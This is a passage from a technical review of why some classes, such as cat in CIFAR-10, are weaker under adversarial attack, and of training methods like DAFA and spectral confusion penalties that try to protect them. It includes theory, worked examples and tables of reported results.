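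The gap between classes in robust accuracy shows no steady trend either. Across the four defences that Tian and colleagues tested, overall robust accuracy rises from 52.1% to 60.7%, while the range between the best and worst classes goes from 46.3 points to 51.1, then 42.6 and 44.8. Robust accuracy for cat is 35% of that for automobile with the weakest defence and 44% with the strongest. Four defences are too few to establish a rule, but these results don't support the claim that classes are less equal in stronger models.

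The penalised score can also fall when a model improves. If the score for automobile, already the highest, rises by 0.10 and nothing else changes, the average of the ten classes rises by 0.01 and the penalty by 0.05. The penalised score therefore falls by 0.04, although no class has become weaker. The lowest class score is more informative for a user who needs every class to be protected, and stronger models do better on that measure. The five CIFAR-10 models with the highest averages also have the five highest scores for their weakest class.

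*GF-Score* is a 2026 paper, but all of its models use defences from about 2018 to 2021. The 2025 results that single out cat and deer also come from an older model, ResNet-18, a small network whose design dates from the mid-2010s. Neither set of results shows which classes are weakest in newer ImageNet classifiers or in vision-language models, which process images together with text.

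## How does the arrangement of the data make some classes easier to attack?

Cat was the weakest class in CIFAR-10 under nearly every defence that researchers tested, so part of the cause may be the photographs themselves. Cats may vary more among themselves than cars do, or they may look more like the other classes. Several theorems relate such properties of the data to how far inputs are from a decision boundary. Most of these theorems apply to two classes together and don't determine which of the two will be weaker.

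### The distance between two averages

The limit that Fawzi and colleagues proved for linear classifiers depends on the distance between the means of the two classes, m₁ and m₂, which they use to measure the classes' distinguishability. Let R be the share of inputs that the classifier gets wrong and M an upper limit on the length of any input. If the classes are equally common and the classifier has no constant term, then in the L2 norm

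average minimal perturbation ≤ ½ ‖m₁ – m₂‖ + 2MR

With a constant term, the last part becomes 4MR. The limit has to rise with the error rate because a useless classifier can be very robust. For example, if a classifier gives every input the same label, no change to an input will change the output.

For a classifier without errors, the result follows from the distance formula for linear classifiers, which divides the size of an input's score by the length of the weight vector. The score is linear in the input, so the average score of a class equals the score of its average input. The average distance over both classes is therefore half the gap between the class means m₁ and m₂, measured perpendicular to the boundary. This is at most half the distance between the means.

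The four-pixel line images from earlier show how low the limit can be. In a vertical image, one column has the value 1.05 and the other 0.05. In a horizontal image, one row has the value 0.95 and the other −0.05. The pixels add up to 2.2 in every vertical image and 1.8 in every horizontal one, so the classifier that uses total brightness has its boundary at 2.

The line is equally likely to be in either position, so every pixel is 0.55 in the average vertical image and 0.45 in the average horizontal image. The two averages differ by 0.1 in each of four pixels, which is an L2 distance of 0.2. The change that fools the classifier has half that length, 0.1, so the classifier is as robust as an accurate linear classifier can be on these images.

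The individual images are much farther apart than the averages. Any vertical image is 1.43 from any horizontal one. The straight line between them must cross the boundary of any accurate classifier, so the two images' minimal perturbations add up to at most 1.43 and average at most 0.71. An accurate linear classifier therefore reaches only about a seventh of the robustness that these images might allow.

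### What a more flexible classifier can use

The quadratic classifier in the same example comes very close to 0.71. It multiplies two differences along the diagonals:

(top left – bottom right) × (bottom left – top right)

The result is 1 for vertical images and –1 for horizontal ones, and the brightness offset cancels out. To change the answer, an attacker has to bring one of the differences to zero. The smallest change that does this has length 0.707 and consists of lowering one corner by 0.5 and raising the opposite corner by 0.5.

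For quadratic classifiers, Fawzi and colleagues compare the classes by the average products of pairs of pixel values, which they collect in matrices C₁ and C₂. For a classifier with no constant term and no errors, and with equally common classes, their limit is

average minimal perturbation ≤ 2 √(K × ½ ‖C₁ – C₂‖)

The double bars stand for the nuclear norm, which measures the size of a matrix by summing its singular values. K caps how lopsided the classifier can be between the two classes, and is 1 for the classifier above. In the line task the limit is 2.19, about three times what any accurate classifier could achieve. This limit doesn't rule out a robust quadratic classifier, but doesn't prove that one exists.

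Fawzi and colleagues then compared two real pairs of classes, the digits 4 and 5 from MNIST and the airplanes and automobiles from CIFAR-10. They scaled every image to length 1 and trained support vector machines, a type of two-class classifier whose flexibility the researcher can set. The distances for the classifiers come from an attack, so they are upper estimates:

| Measure | 4 and 5 | Airplane and automobile |
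|---|---|---|
| Average distance to the nearest image of the other class | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| Linear distinguishability | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| Minimal perturbation, linear classifier | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Minimal perturbation, quadratic classifier | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| Minimal perturbation, most robust classifier tested | 0.32 | 0.06 |

The photographs are closer together than the digits by every measure of distance, and all the classifiers were easier to fool on them. This agrees with the theory, but two pairs from different collections can't confirm it. The linear limit is also far above the measured values. The linear classifier mislabelled 4.8% of the training digits and 14.5% of the training photographs, and with those error rates the formula puts the limit on the average at no less than 0.24 for the digits and 0.35 for the photographs.

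Flexibility helped much more on the digits, where the minimal perturbation rose fourfold, than on the photographs. Fawzi and colleagues also trained three convolutional networks (networks that filter images for local patterns) on all ten CIFAR-10 classes, each with an error rate of about 35%. Robustness rose clearly with a second layer and only slightly with a third. Adding more filters to a single layer made almost no difference.

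These limits restrict the distance to the boundary averaged over both classes. Each class's own average depends on where the boundary lies, as it did for the classes on a line, so we can't tell from these limits which class is weaker.

### A limit for a single class

Dohmatob derives a limit for one class at a time. Let e be the classifier's error rate on the class without an attack, and σ the spread of the class. In the L2 norm,

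average distance to an error ≤ σ × (√(2 ln(1/e)) + √(π/2))

The theorem requires the class's distribution to be concentrated, meaning that most inputs lie near any region that holds a substantial fraction of the class. Formally, the distribution must satisfy Talagrand's transportation-cost inequality. Gaussian distributions do, with σ as the standard deviation in the direction where the class varies most. If a classifier mislabels 5% of a Gaussian class, nearly all the other inputs must lie within a few σ of the mislabelled region.

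For a spread of 1, the limit is 3.05 at an error rate of 20%, 3.70 at 5% and 4.29 at 1%. The limit rises only slowly as accuracy improves, but it doubles when the spread doubles. At a fixed error rate, a class that varies more can therefore lie farther from its errors. However, wide variation can also make a class's inputs overlap more with those of other classes, which raises its error rate and can make it easier to attack.

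Dohmatob also states an L-infinity version, which divides the limit by the square root of the number of features. That version fails for some classifiers. Suppose a class has 784 independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the classifier errs whenever the first feature is more than 1.645 above its mean. This happens for 5% of inputs, so the claimed limit is 3.70 / 28, or 0.13. But only a change to the first feature can cause an error, and the average change needed is about 1.67, which is well above 0.13. The L2 limit of 3.70 still holds.

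It is uncertain whether images are concentrated enough for the theorem to apply. Dohmatob attacked a network that had 98% accuracy on MNIST. As the attack budget grew, the network's accuracy fell slowly at first and then very fast, as the theory predicts for concentrated data. The test combined all ten digits, so it doesn't show whether a digit whose images are more spread out has a higher limit.

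### The lowest error that any classifier could have

Dohmatob's class limit becomes infinite for a classifier that makes no errors on the class. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) avoids this problem by calculating the lowest error rate under attack that any classifier could achieve on two equally common classes. If an attacker can turn an image from each class into the same image, no classifier can label both correctly under attack.

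Their method pairs each input of one class with an input of the other. A pair costs 0 if the attacker can make its two members identical within the budget, and 1 if not. In the L2 and L-infinity norms, the cost is 0 when the inputs are no more than twice the budget apart, since the attacker can move each of them halfway. Optimal transport is the branch of mathematics that finds the pairing with the lowest average cost, C. Bhagoji and colleagues prove that

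lowest possible error rate = (1 – C) / 2

For example, if class A has four inputs at 0, 3, 10 and 20, class B has four at 1, 4, 15 and 30, and the budget is 1, the best pairing matches 0 with 1 and 3 with 4 at zero cost. The other two pairs cost 1 each, so C is 0.5 and the lowest possible error rate is 25%, or two of the eight inputs. A classifier can make both errors on A, both on B, or one on each. So the lowest error rate possible for any classifier, even when it is known exactly, doesn't determine which class is harder to attack.

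For two Gaussian classes with the same spread σ in every direction and centres a distance D apart, the lowest error under an L2 attack of budget ε is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds (D/2 – ε)/σ. A boundary halfway between the centres achieves this error and gives both classes the same error rate. With D = 2 and σ = 1, the error is 16% without an attack and 31% at a budget of 0.5. With D = 4, the figures are 2% and 7%.

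Bhagoji and colleagues compared the lowest possible error with the error of robustly trained networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. The gap widened as the attacker's budget grew, most of all on CIFAR-10. This suggests that much of the error on CIFAR-10 comes from the models and their training. However, the lowest possible error was computed only for a finite set of images. Other images in a class may lie closer to the other class, so the lowest possible error for the full class could be higher.

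Dohmatob (2020), in *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness*, also uses optimal transport and derives explicit lower limits on the error from the shapes of the class distributions. Like the pairing method, this approach does not need to assume that a classifier already makes errors without an attack.

With more than two classes, knowing which pairs of inputs an attacker can confuse isn't enough to determine the best possible accuracy. *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker* (2023) compares a case in which an attacker can confuse any two of three inputs with one in which all three can become the same image. Suppose three equally likely inputs, one from each class, sit at the corners of an equilateral triangle. If the sides are 1.9 times the attacker's budget, the attacker can make any two inputs identical, but not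 all three. A classifier that picks at random between the two possible labels is then right half the time. If the sides are 1.7 times the budget, the attacker can make all three identical, and the best possible accuracy falls to a third.

### Spread or closeness?

Xu and colleagues, whose experiments showed the large gap between cat and car, explained such gaps by how much each class varies. In their theory, a class with more variation is harder to classify, and the gap between it and a less varied class is larger under attack. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2024) argue in *DAFA* that closeness to other classes matters more, and they base a training method on this idea.

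Their theory uses a model with two equally common Gaussian classes. In one dimension, the harder class has its centre at η and standard deviation σ, which is greater than 1. The easier class has its centre at –αη and a standard deviation of 1. Raising α moves the classes apart. The classifier is a single boundary, placed to minimise the average error of the two classes. The error rate of the harder class is then the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is less than

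–Ag + √((A/σ)²g² + 2 ln σ / (σ² – 1))

where A = 2σ / (σ² – 1) and g = (1 + α)η/2 – ε. Without an attack, ε is 0. For σ = 2 and η = 1, A is 4/3. With α = 1, g is 1 without an attack and 0.5 at a budget of 0.5. The expression then equals –0.38 and 0.09, which gives error rates of 0.35 and 0.54. These are the results for two values of α, with the easier class included:

| Class | α | Error without attack | Error under attack |
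|---|---|---|---|
| Harder (σ = 2) | 1 | 35.2% | 53.6% |
| Easier | 1 | 10.8% | 11.9% |
| Harder (σ = 2) | 3 | 12.1% | 21.5% |
| Easier | 3 | 4.8% | 7.8% |

Moving the classes apart lowers the error of the harder class and narrows the gap between the two classes' error rates. Lee and colleagues prove that both effects hold in general in this model. The attack also widens this gap more when the classes are closer, by 17 points for α = 1 compared with 6 points for α = 3. Their proof of this result also requires the classes to be far enough apart relative to σ.

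In this model, though, one class is harder than the other only when their spreads differ, so the model doesn't show that closeness matters more than spread. If σ were 1, both classes would have an error rate under attack of 31% at α = 1 and 7% at α = 3. The distance between the two classes is the same for both, so it can't make one weaker than the other by itself. It only changes the size of the gap that a difference in spread creates.

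When there are three or more classes, the distances between them can create a gap in error rates even if they all have the same spread. Lee and colleagues give an example with three equally wide Gaussian classes in a row, where the middle one is the hardest to classify. In the earlier example, classes A, B and C have centres at 0, 2 and 6, with boundaries at 1 and 4. If each class has a standard deviation of 1, the error rates without an attack are 16% for A, 18% for B and 2% for C. An attack with a budget of 0.5 raises them to 31%, 38% and 7%, which nearly doubles the gap between B and C.

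### Cats among animals and cats among vehicles

Lee and colleagues tested the effect of neighbouring classes by training two networks with TRADES, one of the defences Tian and colleagues compared. One network learned to classify cats, horses, deer, dogs and birds, and the other learned to classify cats, planes, ships, trucks and cars. Under a strong attack, cat had the lowest robust accuracy of the five classes in the animal task and the highest in the vehicle task.

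Cat went from last place to first when the researchers changed the neighbouring classes and kept the cat pictures the same. The spread of the cat pictures in the input space therefore can't explain the change. This experiment is better evidence than a correlation, and it shows that the rank of a class depends partly on the other classes in the task.

The result of replacing animals with vehicles is weaker evidence that distance is the reason, because the replacement changes more than the distance from the cat class. Vehicle pictures often have backgrounds of road, sea or sky, which could help a network distinguish them from cats. Cat was also the only animal in the vehicle task, while the four vehicle classes had one another as neighbours.

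The animal task also leaves unexplained why cat came last, since all five classes had four other animals as neighbours. One possible reason is that cats and dogs are especially close, and Tian and colleagues found that a network labelled about a quarter of attacked cats as dogs. But that closeness is mutual, so it doesn't explain why cat ranked below dog. Cats may also vary more than dogs, or be closer to the remaining animals. Lee and colleagues could have distinguished between these possibilities by removing only the dogs, or by replacing one animal at a time.

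In another test, Lee and colleagues trained networks to tell birds from one other class, which was deer, horse or truck, in order of increasing distance from birds. Robust accuracy for birds rose with distance, and the accuracy gap between birds and the other class shrank, as the two-Gaussian model predicts. But three results would fall into the predicted order by chance one time in six. Birds also had lower accuracy than the other class in most pairings. Distance is the same for both members of a pair, so something else must make birds harder. Lee and colleagues chose deer, horse and truck partly because the three had almost equal accuracy when paired with one another, which suggests that they are similar in spread or difficulty.

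### Ten classes and a trained network's features

Lee and colleagues compared the two explanations on CIFAR-10 by calculating each class's average distance to the other nine and the variance within each class. They report that distance correlated significantly with robust accuracy, with closer classes doing worse, but that variance had no apparent correlation with it. They conclude that distance matters more than variance under attack.

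With only ten classes, a correlation has to exceed about 0.63 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so variance could have a fairly strong relationship with accuracy and still appear to have none.

The ten classes also fall into two groups, six animals and four vehicles. If classes in the same group are 1 apart and classes in different groups are 2 apart, an animal class has an average distance of 1.44 from the other nine, and a vehicle class has an average of 1.67 because it has fewer classes in its own group. Tian and colleagues found that, under standard adversarial training, all four vehicles had higher robust accuracy than all six animals. A correlation between distance and accuracy could therefore reflect a single difference between animals and vehicles, whatever its cause. Testing whether distance also predicts accuracy within each group would be more informative.

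The way Lee and colleagues measured distance is a larger problem. They averaged the output of the network's second-to-last layer, rather than the pixels, over each class's images and calculated the Euclidean distance between the averages. The network was the adversarially trained TRADES model itself. Training adjusts that layer to separate the classes, so a class that the network has learned badly may end up close to others there even if its images are well separated from theirs.

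Suppose a network places every image at a fixed point for the class it predicts. If it mistakes 30% of cats for dogs and recognises every dog, the average position of the cat images moves 30% of the way to the dog average. The errors shorten the measured distance between the two averages by 30%, so this distance would correlate with accuracy however the original images were arranged.

The same objection applies to variance. Xu and colleagues' theory concerns the spread of the inputs, whereas Lee and colleagues measured the spread of the network's features. Training can compress a varied class into a small region of the feature space, so a lack of correlation with feature spread doesn't refute the theory. Researchers could avoid the problem by measuring distance and spread with a network trained on different images, or by asking people how similar the classes look, because the robust model's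 errors couldn't affect measures fixed before it was trained.

### What the data fix and what the model chooses

In the two-Gaussian model, it is possible to separate the effect of the data from that of the classifier. Take σ = 2, η = 1 and α = 1, so that the wide class has its centre at 1 and the narrow class at –1. Without an attack, the boundary with the lowest average error is at 0.24. At a budget of 0.5, the best boundary moves to 0.68, closer to the centre of the wide class. These are the error rates under attack for three positions of the boundary:

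| Boundary | Wide class | Narrow class | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 (lowest average error without attack) | 44.8% | 23.0% | 33.9% |
| 0.68 (lowest average error under attack) | 53.6% | 11.9% | 32.7% |
| –0.17 (equal errors) | 36.9% | 36.9% | 36.9% |

With the boundary at 0.24, the attack raises the error of the wide class from 35% to 45%. Moving the boundary raises it further, to 54%. The move protects the narrow class but lowers the average error by only about 1 point. A developer who wanted equal protection would have to accept an average error about 4 points higher.

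The data determine which combinations of per-class error rates are possible and the lowest possible average. They never make errors on a particular class unavoidable, because a classifier that labels every image "cat" makes no mistakes on cats, however large a perturbation the attacker may use. The data make a class hard to protect only in the sense that reducing its errors adds many errors on other classes. How the errors are divided among classes depends on the training objective, the type of model and how training turns out.

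The swap from animals to vehicles is the best evidence that closeness to other classes makes cats in CIFAR-10 easier to attack. It is still unclear how much the spread of the cat pictures contributes, and how much of the gap comes from training to minimise average error. Tian and colleagues raised robust accuracy for cats by 14 points by using white backgrounds, but this doesn't isolate the effect of spread, because the white backgrounds made the cat pictures more alike and may also have made them less like pictures of dogs.

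## Can training that uses class distances protect the weak classes?

Adversarial training minimises the average loss, so developers can help weak classes by giving errors on them more weight. Most such methods base the weights on each class's accuracy. DAFA, the method that Lee and colleagues built on their distance theory, also uses information about which classes the model confuses, and it lowers the weights of a weak class's close neighbours. On CIFAR-10 it raised the robust accuracy of the weakest class from 21.31% to 30.53%, while the average fell only from 49.80% to 49.05%. There is less evidence that using the distances caused the gain.

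### Weighting classes by accuracy

*Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) reviews the methods that researchers most often compare:

- FRL (Fair Robust Learning), which Xu and colleagues proposed after finding the gap between cat and car, changes the loss weight and the training budget of each class according to its accuracy.
- CFA (Class-wise Calibrated Fair Adversarial Training) adjusts the training attack separately for each class. It also changes how the network's parameters are averaged over the course of training.
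- WAT (Worst-class Adversarial Training) repeatedly updates the loss weights to favour the classes that do worst on a separate set of images.
- BAT (Balance Adversarial Training) adjusts the strength of the attack for each source class and tries to spread the resulting errors evenly over the target classes.

*GF-Score* lists several more, including CODA (class-optimal distribution adversarial training), from 2025.

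A higher loss weight has the same effect as extra copies of a class's images. A larger training budget requires the model to give the right label farther from each image, which pushes the decision boundary away from that class. Suppose two equally wide classes have their centres at –1 and 1. With equal budgets, the best boundary is at 0. With a budget of 0.3 for the left class and 0.5 for the right one, it moves to –0.1, a shift of half the difference between the budgets. Lee and colleagues saw the same effect in networks trained to tell birds from cats. The class with the larger budget did better, both with and without an attack.

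### Why DAFA takes weight from neighbours

Methods based on accuracy mainly hold back the strongest classes, such as the vehicles in CIFAR-10. Lee and colleagues found that attacked images of cats are mostly misclassified as other animals, so they argue for moving the boundaries between cats and other animals.

Moving the boundary between a weak class and its nearest neighbour can help the weak class with less harm to other classes. In the example of three equally wide classes on a line, with centres at 0, 2 and 6, the middle class, B, has an error rate of 18% without an attack. Moving the boundary between A and B by 0.09 lowers B's error rate by 2 points and raises A's by 2.2. Few inputs from B lie near its boundary with C, so a developer would have to move that boundary by 0.78 to get the same gain for B, which would raise C's error rate by 8.8 points.

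DAFA builds on TRADES, whose loss has two parts. One is the ordinary loss on the unaltered image, and the other is a penalty on how much an attack can change the model's outputs. DAFA then adds these steps:

1. Train with plain TRADES for 70 of the 110 passes through the data.
2. Calculate P(s,t), the average probability that the model gives to class t on attacked training images of class s. P(s,s) is then the average probability of the correct answer.
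3. Give every class a weight of 1. For every two classes, call the one with the lower probability of a correct answer s and the other t, and move this amount of weight from t to s:

 λ × P(s,t) × P(t,t)

4. Finish the training with the new weights.

The constant λ scales every shift and is 1 for CIFAR-10. Suppose the model gives a weak class's images a probability of 0.2 for the correct class and 0.3 for a neighbouring class, and gives the neighbour's own images a probability of 0.5 for their correct class. The shift is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, so if only these two classes exchange weight, the weak class's weight rises to 1.15 and its neighbour's falls to 0.85. An earlier version of the formula left out the neighbour's probability of 0.5 and would have shifted 0.30. Lee and colleagues added this factor because results improved when, among equally close neighbours, the more accurate ones gave up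 more weight.

Each shift adds as much weight to one class as it takes from another, so the average weight stays at 1. A class with intermediate accuracy loses weight to weaker classes and gains some from stronger ones.

The weight W of an image's true class then enters the loss twice:

W × (loss on the unaltered image) + β × (largest change in the outputs within a budget of W × ε)

The change in the outputs is measured by KL divergence, which shows how far apart two sets of probabilities are. When ε is 8/255, the weak class in the example trains with a budget of 9.2/255 and its neighbour with 6.8/255. The constant β, which balances the two parts, is the same for all classes. The CFA researchers had found that a larger β for the weakest class lowers average accuracy on unaltered images without making that class more robust, and Lee and colleagues saw the same.

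### The comparison on CIFAR-10

Lee and colleagues tested the methods with A³ (adaptive auto attack), a strong attack that adapts its starting points, at an L-infinity budget of 8/255. They first ran each rival with its own training settings and then ran all of them with the same settings. These are the robust accuracies, in percent:

| Method | Average, own settings | Weakest class, own settings | Average, same settings | Weakest class, same settings | Loss per other class |
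|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 49.80 | 21.31 | 49.80 | 21.31 | – |
| FRL | 44.68 | 25.84 | 47.62 | 26.47 | 3.0 |
| CFA | 50.78 | 27.62 | 48.32 | 27.04 | 2.3 |
| BAT | 45.89 | 17.82 | 45.94 | 17.59 | 3.9 |
| WAT | 46.30 | 28.55 | 46.95 | 28.84 | 4.0 |
| DAFA | 49.05 | 30.53 | 49.05 | 30.53 | 1.9 |

The last column estimates the average loss, in points, for the nine classes other than the weakest. It is calculated from the two columns before it and assumes that the same class stays weakest. With DAFA, the average over all ten classes falls by 0.75 points, which is a total of 7.5 points. The weakest class gains 9.2, so the other nine must have lost about 16.7 between them. By design, most of that loss should fall on the weak class's close neighbours.

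DAFA beats WAT by only 1.7 points on the weakest class, and each figure varied by a little over a point between runs and checkpoints. DAFA's advantage is clearer in its cost, which is less than half of WAT's. BAT lowered the weakest class's accuracy under attack but had the highest average accuracy on unaltered images, at 86.7% compared with 82.0% for TRADES.

Much of CFA's gain comes from how it averages parameters. In CFA's own settings, the class-specific training attacks raised the weakest class's accuracy from 20.4% to 22.6%, and adding the averaging raised it to 27.6%. Lee and colleagues combined DAFA with the same averaging and reached 30.5% for the weakest class, with an overall average of 50.1%.

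### Loss weights and budgets

To find out which part of DAFA helps, the team tried the loss weights and the class-specific budgets separately. They also applied both to plain adversarial training with PGD, which trains only on attacked images:

| Change | TRADES, average | TRADES, weakest class | PGD, average | PGD, weakest class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.80 | 21.31 | 48.65 | 18.27 |
| Loss weights only | 49.41 | 28.10 | 48.53 | 25.45 |
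| Budgets only | 49.51 | 23.64 | 48.94 | 15.24 |
| Both | 49.05 | 30.53 | 48.02 | 21.83 |

With TRADES, the loss weights account for about three quarters of the gain. With PGD, however, the larger budget for weak classes lowered the robust accuracy of the weakest class by 3 points and the lowest class accuracy on unaltered images from 64.6% to 54.9%.

Lee and colleagues suggest that a larger budget pushes a weak class's training images so far from the originals that the network assigns the region around the originals to other classes. TRADES prevents this because it also trains on the originals. To check this explanation, they trained a PGD network on random points between each image and its attacked version, and the larger budgets then helped again, by about 2 points. Larger budgets had also helped with PGD when the only classes were birds and cats, so results from two classes may not hold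 for ten.

The size of the shifts matters too. Increasing λ from 1 to 1.5 raised the weakest class to 32.0%, but at λ = 2 that class fell back to 29.3% and the average dropped to 47.4%. On a larger network, WideResNet-28, the weakest class had a similar gain at the default setting, from 26.2% to 34.2%.

### One more image on CIFAR-100

On CIFAR-100, DAFA raised the weakest class's robust accuracy from 1.33% to 2.33%, while the average fell from 25.60% to 25.08%. Each class has only 100 test images, so that gain amounts to one more correctly classified image. The lowest of 100 noisy class accuracies also depends partly on luck. On STL-10, which has ten classes and only 5,000 training images, the weakest class rose from 7.7% to 10.7% and the average fell by 1.4 points.

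Lee and colleagues also report a score, ρ, which adds the relative change in the weakest class's accuracy to the relative change in average accuracy. The printed formula subtracts the second term, but the reported values match a sum. DAFA scores higher on CIFAR-100 (0.73) than on CIFAR-10 (0.42), although the weakest class gained only one correctly classified image on CIFAR-100 and 92 on CIFAR-10. Absolute accuracies are more informative when the weakest class's starting accuracy is close to zero.

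### Is it the distance that helps?

DAFA infers the distance between classes from the model's confusions, which are tied to accuracy. The probabilities for a class add up to 1, so if the correct answer gets 0.2 for the weakest class, the wrong classes share 0.8. If the correct answer gets 0.5 for every other class, the weakest class gains 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 in weight, however the 0.8 is divided. The confusions determine only how much of that weight each of the other classes loses. If all nine are equally likely, each loses about 0.04. If one neighbour has a probability of 0.3, it loses 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15.

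Lee and colleagues also tried a version that measures closeness by the angle between the classes' average features. It raised the weakest class to 29.6%, nearly as much as the original did. They note that these similarities varied little between pairs of classes, and they set λ to 0.1 for that reason. If the similarities were all equal, the weights would depend only on the order of the classes by accuracy, and would run from about 0.91 for the strongest class to 1.09 for the weakest. The method therefore seems to work almost as well with little information about distance.

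The comparison with FRL can't show whether DAFA's choice of neighbours helps, because the two methods also differ in other ways. A direct test would give each weak class the same extra weight as DAFA does but take it equally from all the stronger classes. If the average fell further than under DAFA, or the weak class gained less, that would show that the choice of neighbours helps.

### Placing the classes at equal distances

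Another approach is to fix the class centres in the network's feature space before training, so that no class has a closer neighbour than any other. Ten points can all be the same distance from one another in a space with at least nine dimensions, just as three points can in a plane. If each centre is at distance 1 from the origin and the ten are spread as widely as possible, any two are 1.49 apart. Training then pulls each image's features towards the centre of its class, and the model predicts the class with the nearest centre. Features at a centre are therefore 0.75 from the boundary with every other class.

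This equality holds for the features, but an attacker changes pixels. If a pixel change of length 1 moves a cat's features by 10 and a car's by 2, the cat is about 0.07 from the boundary in pixels and the car is about 0.37 from it.

Ordinary training often moves towards such an arrangement by itself. Late in training, the features of each class tend to gather around one point and the class centres to spread out evenly, a pattern known as neural collapse. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* that the collapse remains incomplete on hard datasets such as ImageNet. Ordinarily trained networks are still easy to attack, so spacing the classes evenly probably gives little protection unless the training also limits how far an attack can move the features.

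### Penalising the pattern of confusions

FRL and DAFA set their weights from the training images. *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that the weakest class on the training images may not be the weakest on the test images. FRL and a later weighting method, FAAL (Fairness-Aware Adversarial Learning), made the class rankings on the training and test images agree even less. The paper didn't test DAFA, but the same problem could affect it.

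Instead of choosing class weights, they add a penalty on the confusion matrix under attack. Each column of this matrix stands for a true class, and its entries are the shares of that class's images that the model gives each wrong label. A column therefore adds up to the error rate of its class, and the largest column sum is the error rate of the weakest class. The penalty applies to the spectral norm, the most that the matrix can lengthen any vector. Three examples with three classes show how the norm behaves:

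| Errors under attack | Average error | Weakest class's error | Spectral norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every class 40%, split evenly | 40% | 40% | 0.40 |
| A and B mistaken for each other 60% of the time, C always right | 40% | 60% | 0.60 |
| A wrong 60% of the time, split evenly, B and C always right | 20% | 60% | 0.42 |

The first two rows have the same average error, but the norm is higher in the second, so the penalty discourages errors concentrated in one pair of classes. In the third row, the norm is well below the weakest class's error rate.

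Jin and colleagues prove an upper limit on the weakest class's error rate on new images. The limit equals the norm on the training images times a constant, plus a term that depends on the network and the number of images. The constant can be as large as the square root of the number of classes, or 3.16 for ten classes. In a million random matrices, the largest constant needed was 1.16, but random matrices spread errors over all the classes. If all the errors are on images from one class out of ten, and they are spread evenly over the other nine, the constant has to be 3, so the limit is loosest when a single class is weak.

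Training can't use an error count directly because the count has no useful gradient, so the method replaces each count with a KL divergence that measures how wrong the outputs are. It then weights the errors for each class pair by how strongly that pair affects the norm. This weighting is more specific than that of DAFA, which sets one weight per class.

The team fine-tuned a large network, WideResNet-34-10, that had already been trained with TRADES. These are the robust accuracies on CIFAR-10, in percent, under AutoAttack at an L-infinity budget of 8/255:

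| Fine-tuning | Average | Weakest class | Strongest class |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.51 | 23.20 | 77.10 |
| FRL | 49.97 | 35.40 | 75.70 |
| FAAL | 52.45 | 35.40 | 77.50 |
| Spectral penalty | 53.46 | 36.30 | 78.50 |

With the spectral penalty, the weakest class gains 13 points and the strongest gains 1.4. The total over ten classes rises by only 9.5 points, so the eight classes in between lose an average of about 0.6 points. Part of the rise in the average could come from the two extra passes of training, which the first model in the table didn't have.

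The other classes lost more accuracy when the starting model was better. After TRADES with adversarial weight perturbation, which also perturbs the network's parameters during training, the penalty raised the weakest class from 25.8% to 37.0% but lowered the average from 56.2% to 54.7%, so the other classes lost nearly 3 points each on average. On an even stronger network trained with a million generated images, the version with the larger gain raised the weakest class from 35.1% to 39.3% and lowered the average from 63.3% to 62.7%.

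These results can't be used to rank the spectral penalty against DAFA. The weakest class reached 34.9% with the spectral penalty and 30.9% with DAFA, but Jin and colleagues report their best result, while Lee and colleagues average over 15 checkpoints. Both teams trained small networks of similar design from scratch, but FRL gained 12 points for the weakest class in Jin and colleagues' test and only 5 in Lee and colleagues' test, which used shared settings. The result also depends heavily on the penalty's strength. The weakest class scored 24.4%, 33.8% and 30.1% at settings of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and Jin and colleagues used 0.3.

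On CIFAR-100, the weakest class rose from 1% to 3% or 4%, depending on the version, which is again a difference of a few images.

A related method applies the idea to smoothed classifiers, which label many noisy copies of an image and output the most common answer. Smoothing can guarantee that no change below a certain size alters the label. *Principal Eigenvalue Regularization for Improved Worst-Class Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (2025) penalises the largest eigenvalue of the confusion matrix during training, to spread the guaranteed robustness more evenly over the classes. A gain in guaranteed robustness would not depend on how well an attack searches for changes that alter the label.

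### Margins and hard examples

The margin method of Zhu and colleagues deals with accuracy on unaltered images, which also varies between classes. An ordinary ResNet-50 labels every test image correctly in its best ImageNet class and 16% in its worst. Before calculating the loss, the method divides an image's logits by a number, γ, that depends on the image's true class. With two classes, if the true class's logit leads by 2, its probability is 88% when γ is 1 and 73% when γ is 2. A class with a larger γ therefore needs a larger lead before its loss becomes small. The method also adds a penalty that pulls together the features of images in the same class when those features lie far apart.

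Zhu and colleagues add the squared length of a class's average feature vector to the squared spread of its features around that average, then set the class's γ in proportion to the cube root of the sum. γ therefore doesn't depend on spread alone, and a compact class whose features lie far from the origin also gets a large γ. Zhu and colleagues found that hard classes have more widely spread features, whereas Lee and colleagues found no relationship between spread and accuracy under attack.

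On seven datasets, the method improved accuracy on the hard classes and, slightly, on the easy ones. But accuracy was measured without an attack, and a larger logit lead doesn't guarantee a larger distance to the boundary.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), who also developed DAFA, turn from hard classes to hard images in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*. They argue that an attack makes hard training images much harder and easy ones only slightly harder. In a simple two-class model, an image's influence on the parameters is proportional to one minus the probability of its correct class, if differences in image size are ignored. An attack that lowers the logit by 0.5 raises this value from 0.27 to 0.38 for an image whose logit is 1 on the correct side of the boundary, but only from 0.02 to 0.03 for an image whose logit is 4.

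In experiments on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy on test images began to fall just as the network started to fit the 10,000 hardest training images. Removing hard images partway through training raised accuracy, and more so with adversarial training than with ordinary training. The proposed method keeps these images but softens their labels by setting the target probability for the correct class below 1, with lower targets for harder images.

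DAFA and label softening could have opposite effects on weak classes. DAFA increases the weight of every image in a weak class, while softening reduces the pressure to fit hard images. If many of the hardest images are cats, softening their labels could raise average robust accuracy while lowering it for cats. The reported improvement in overall robustness doesn't rule this out, because it combines all the classes.

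### Passing robustness to a smaller model

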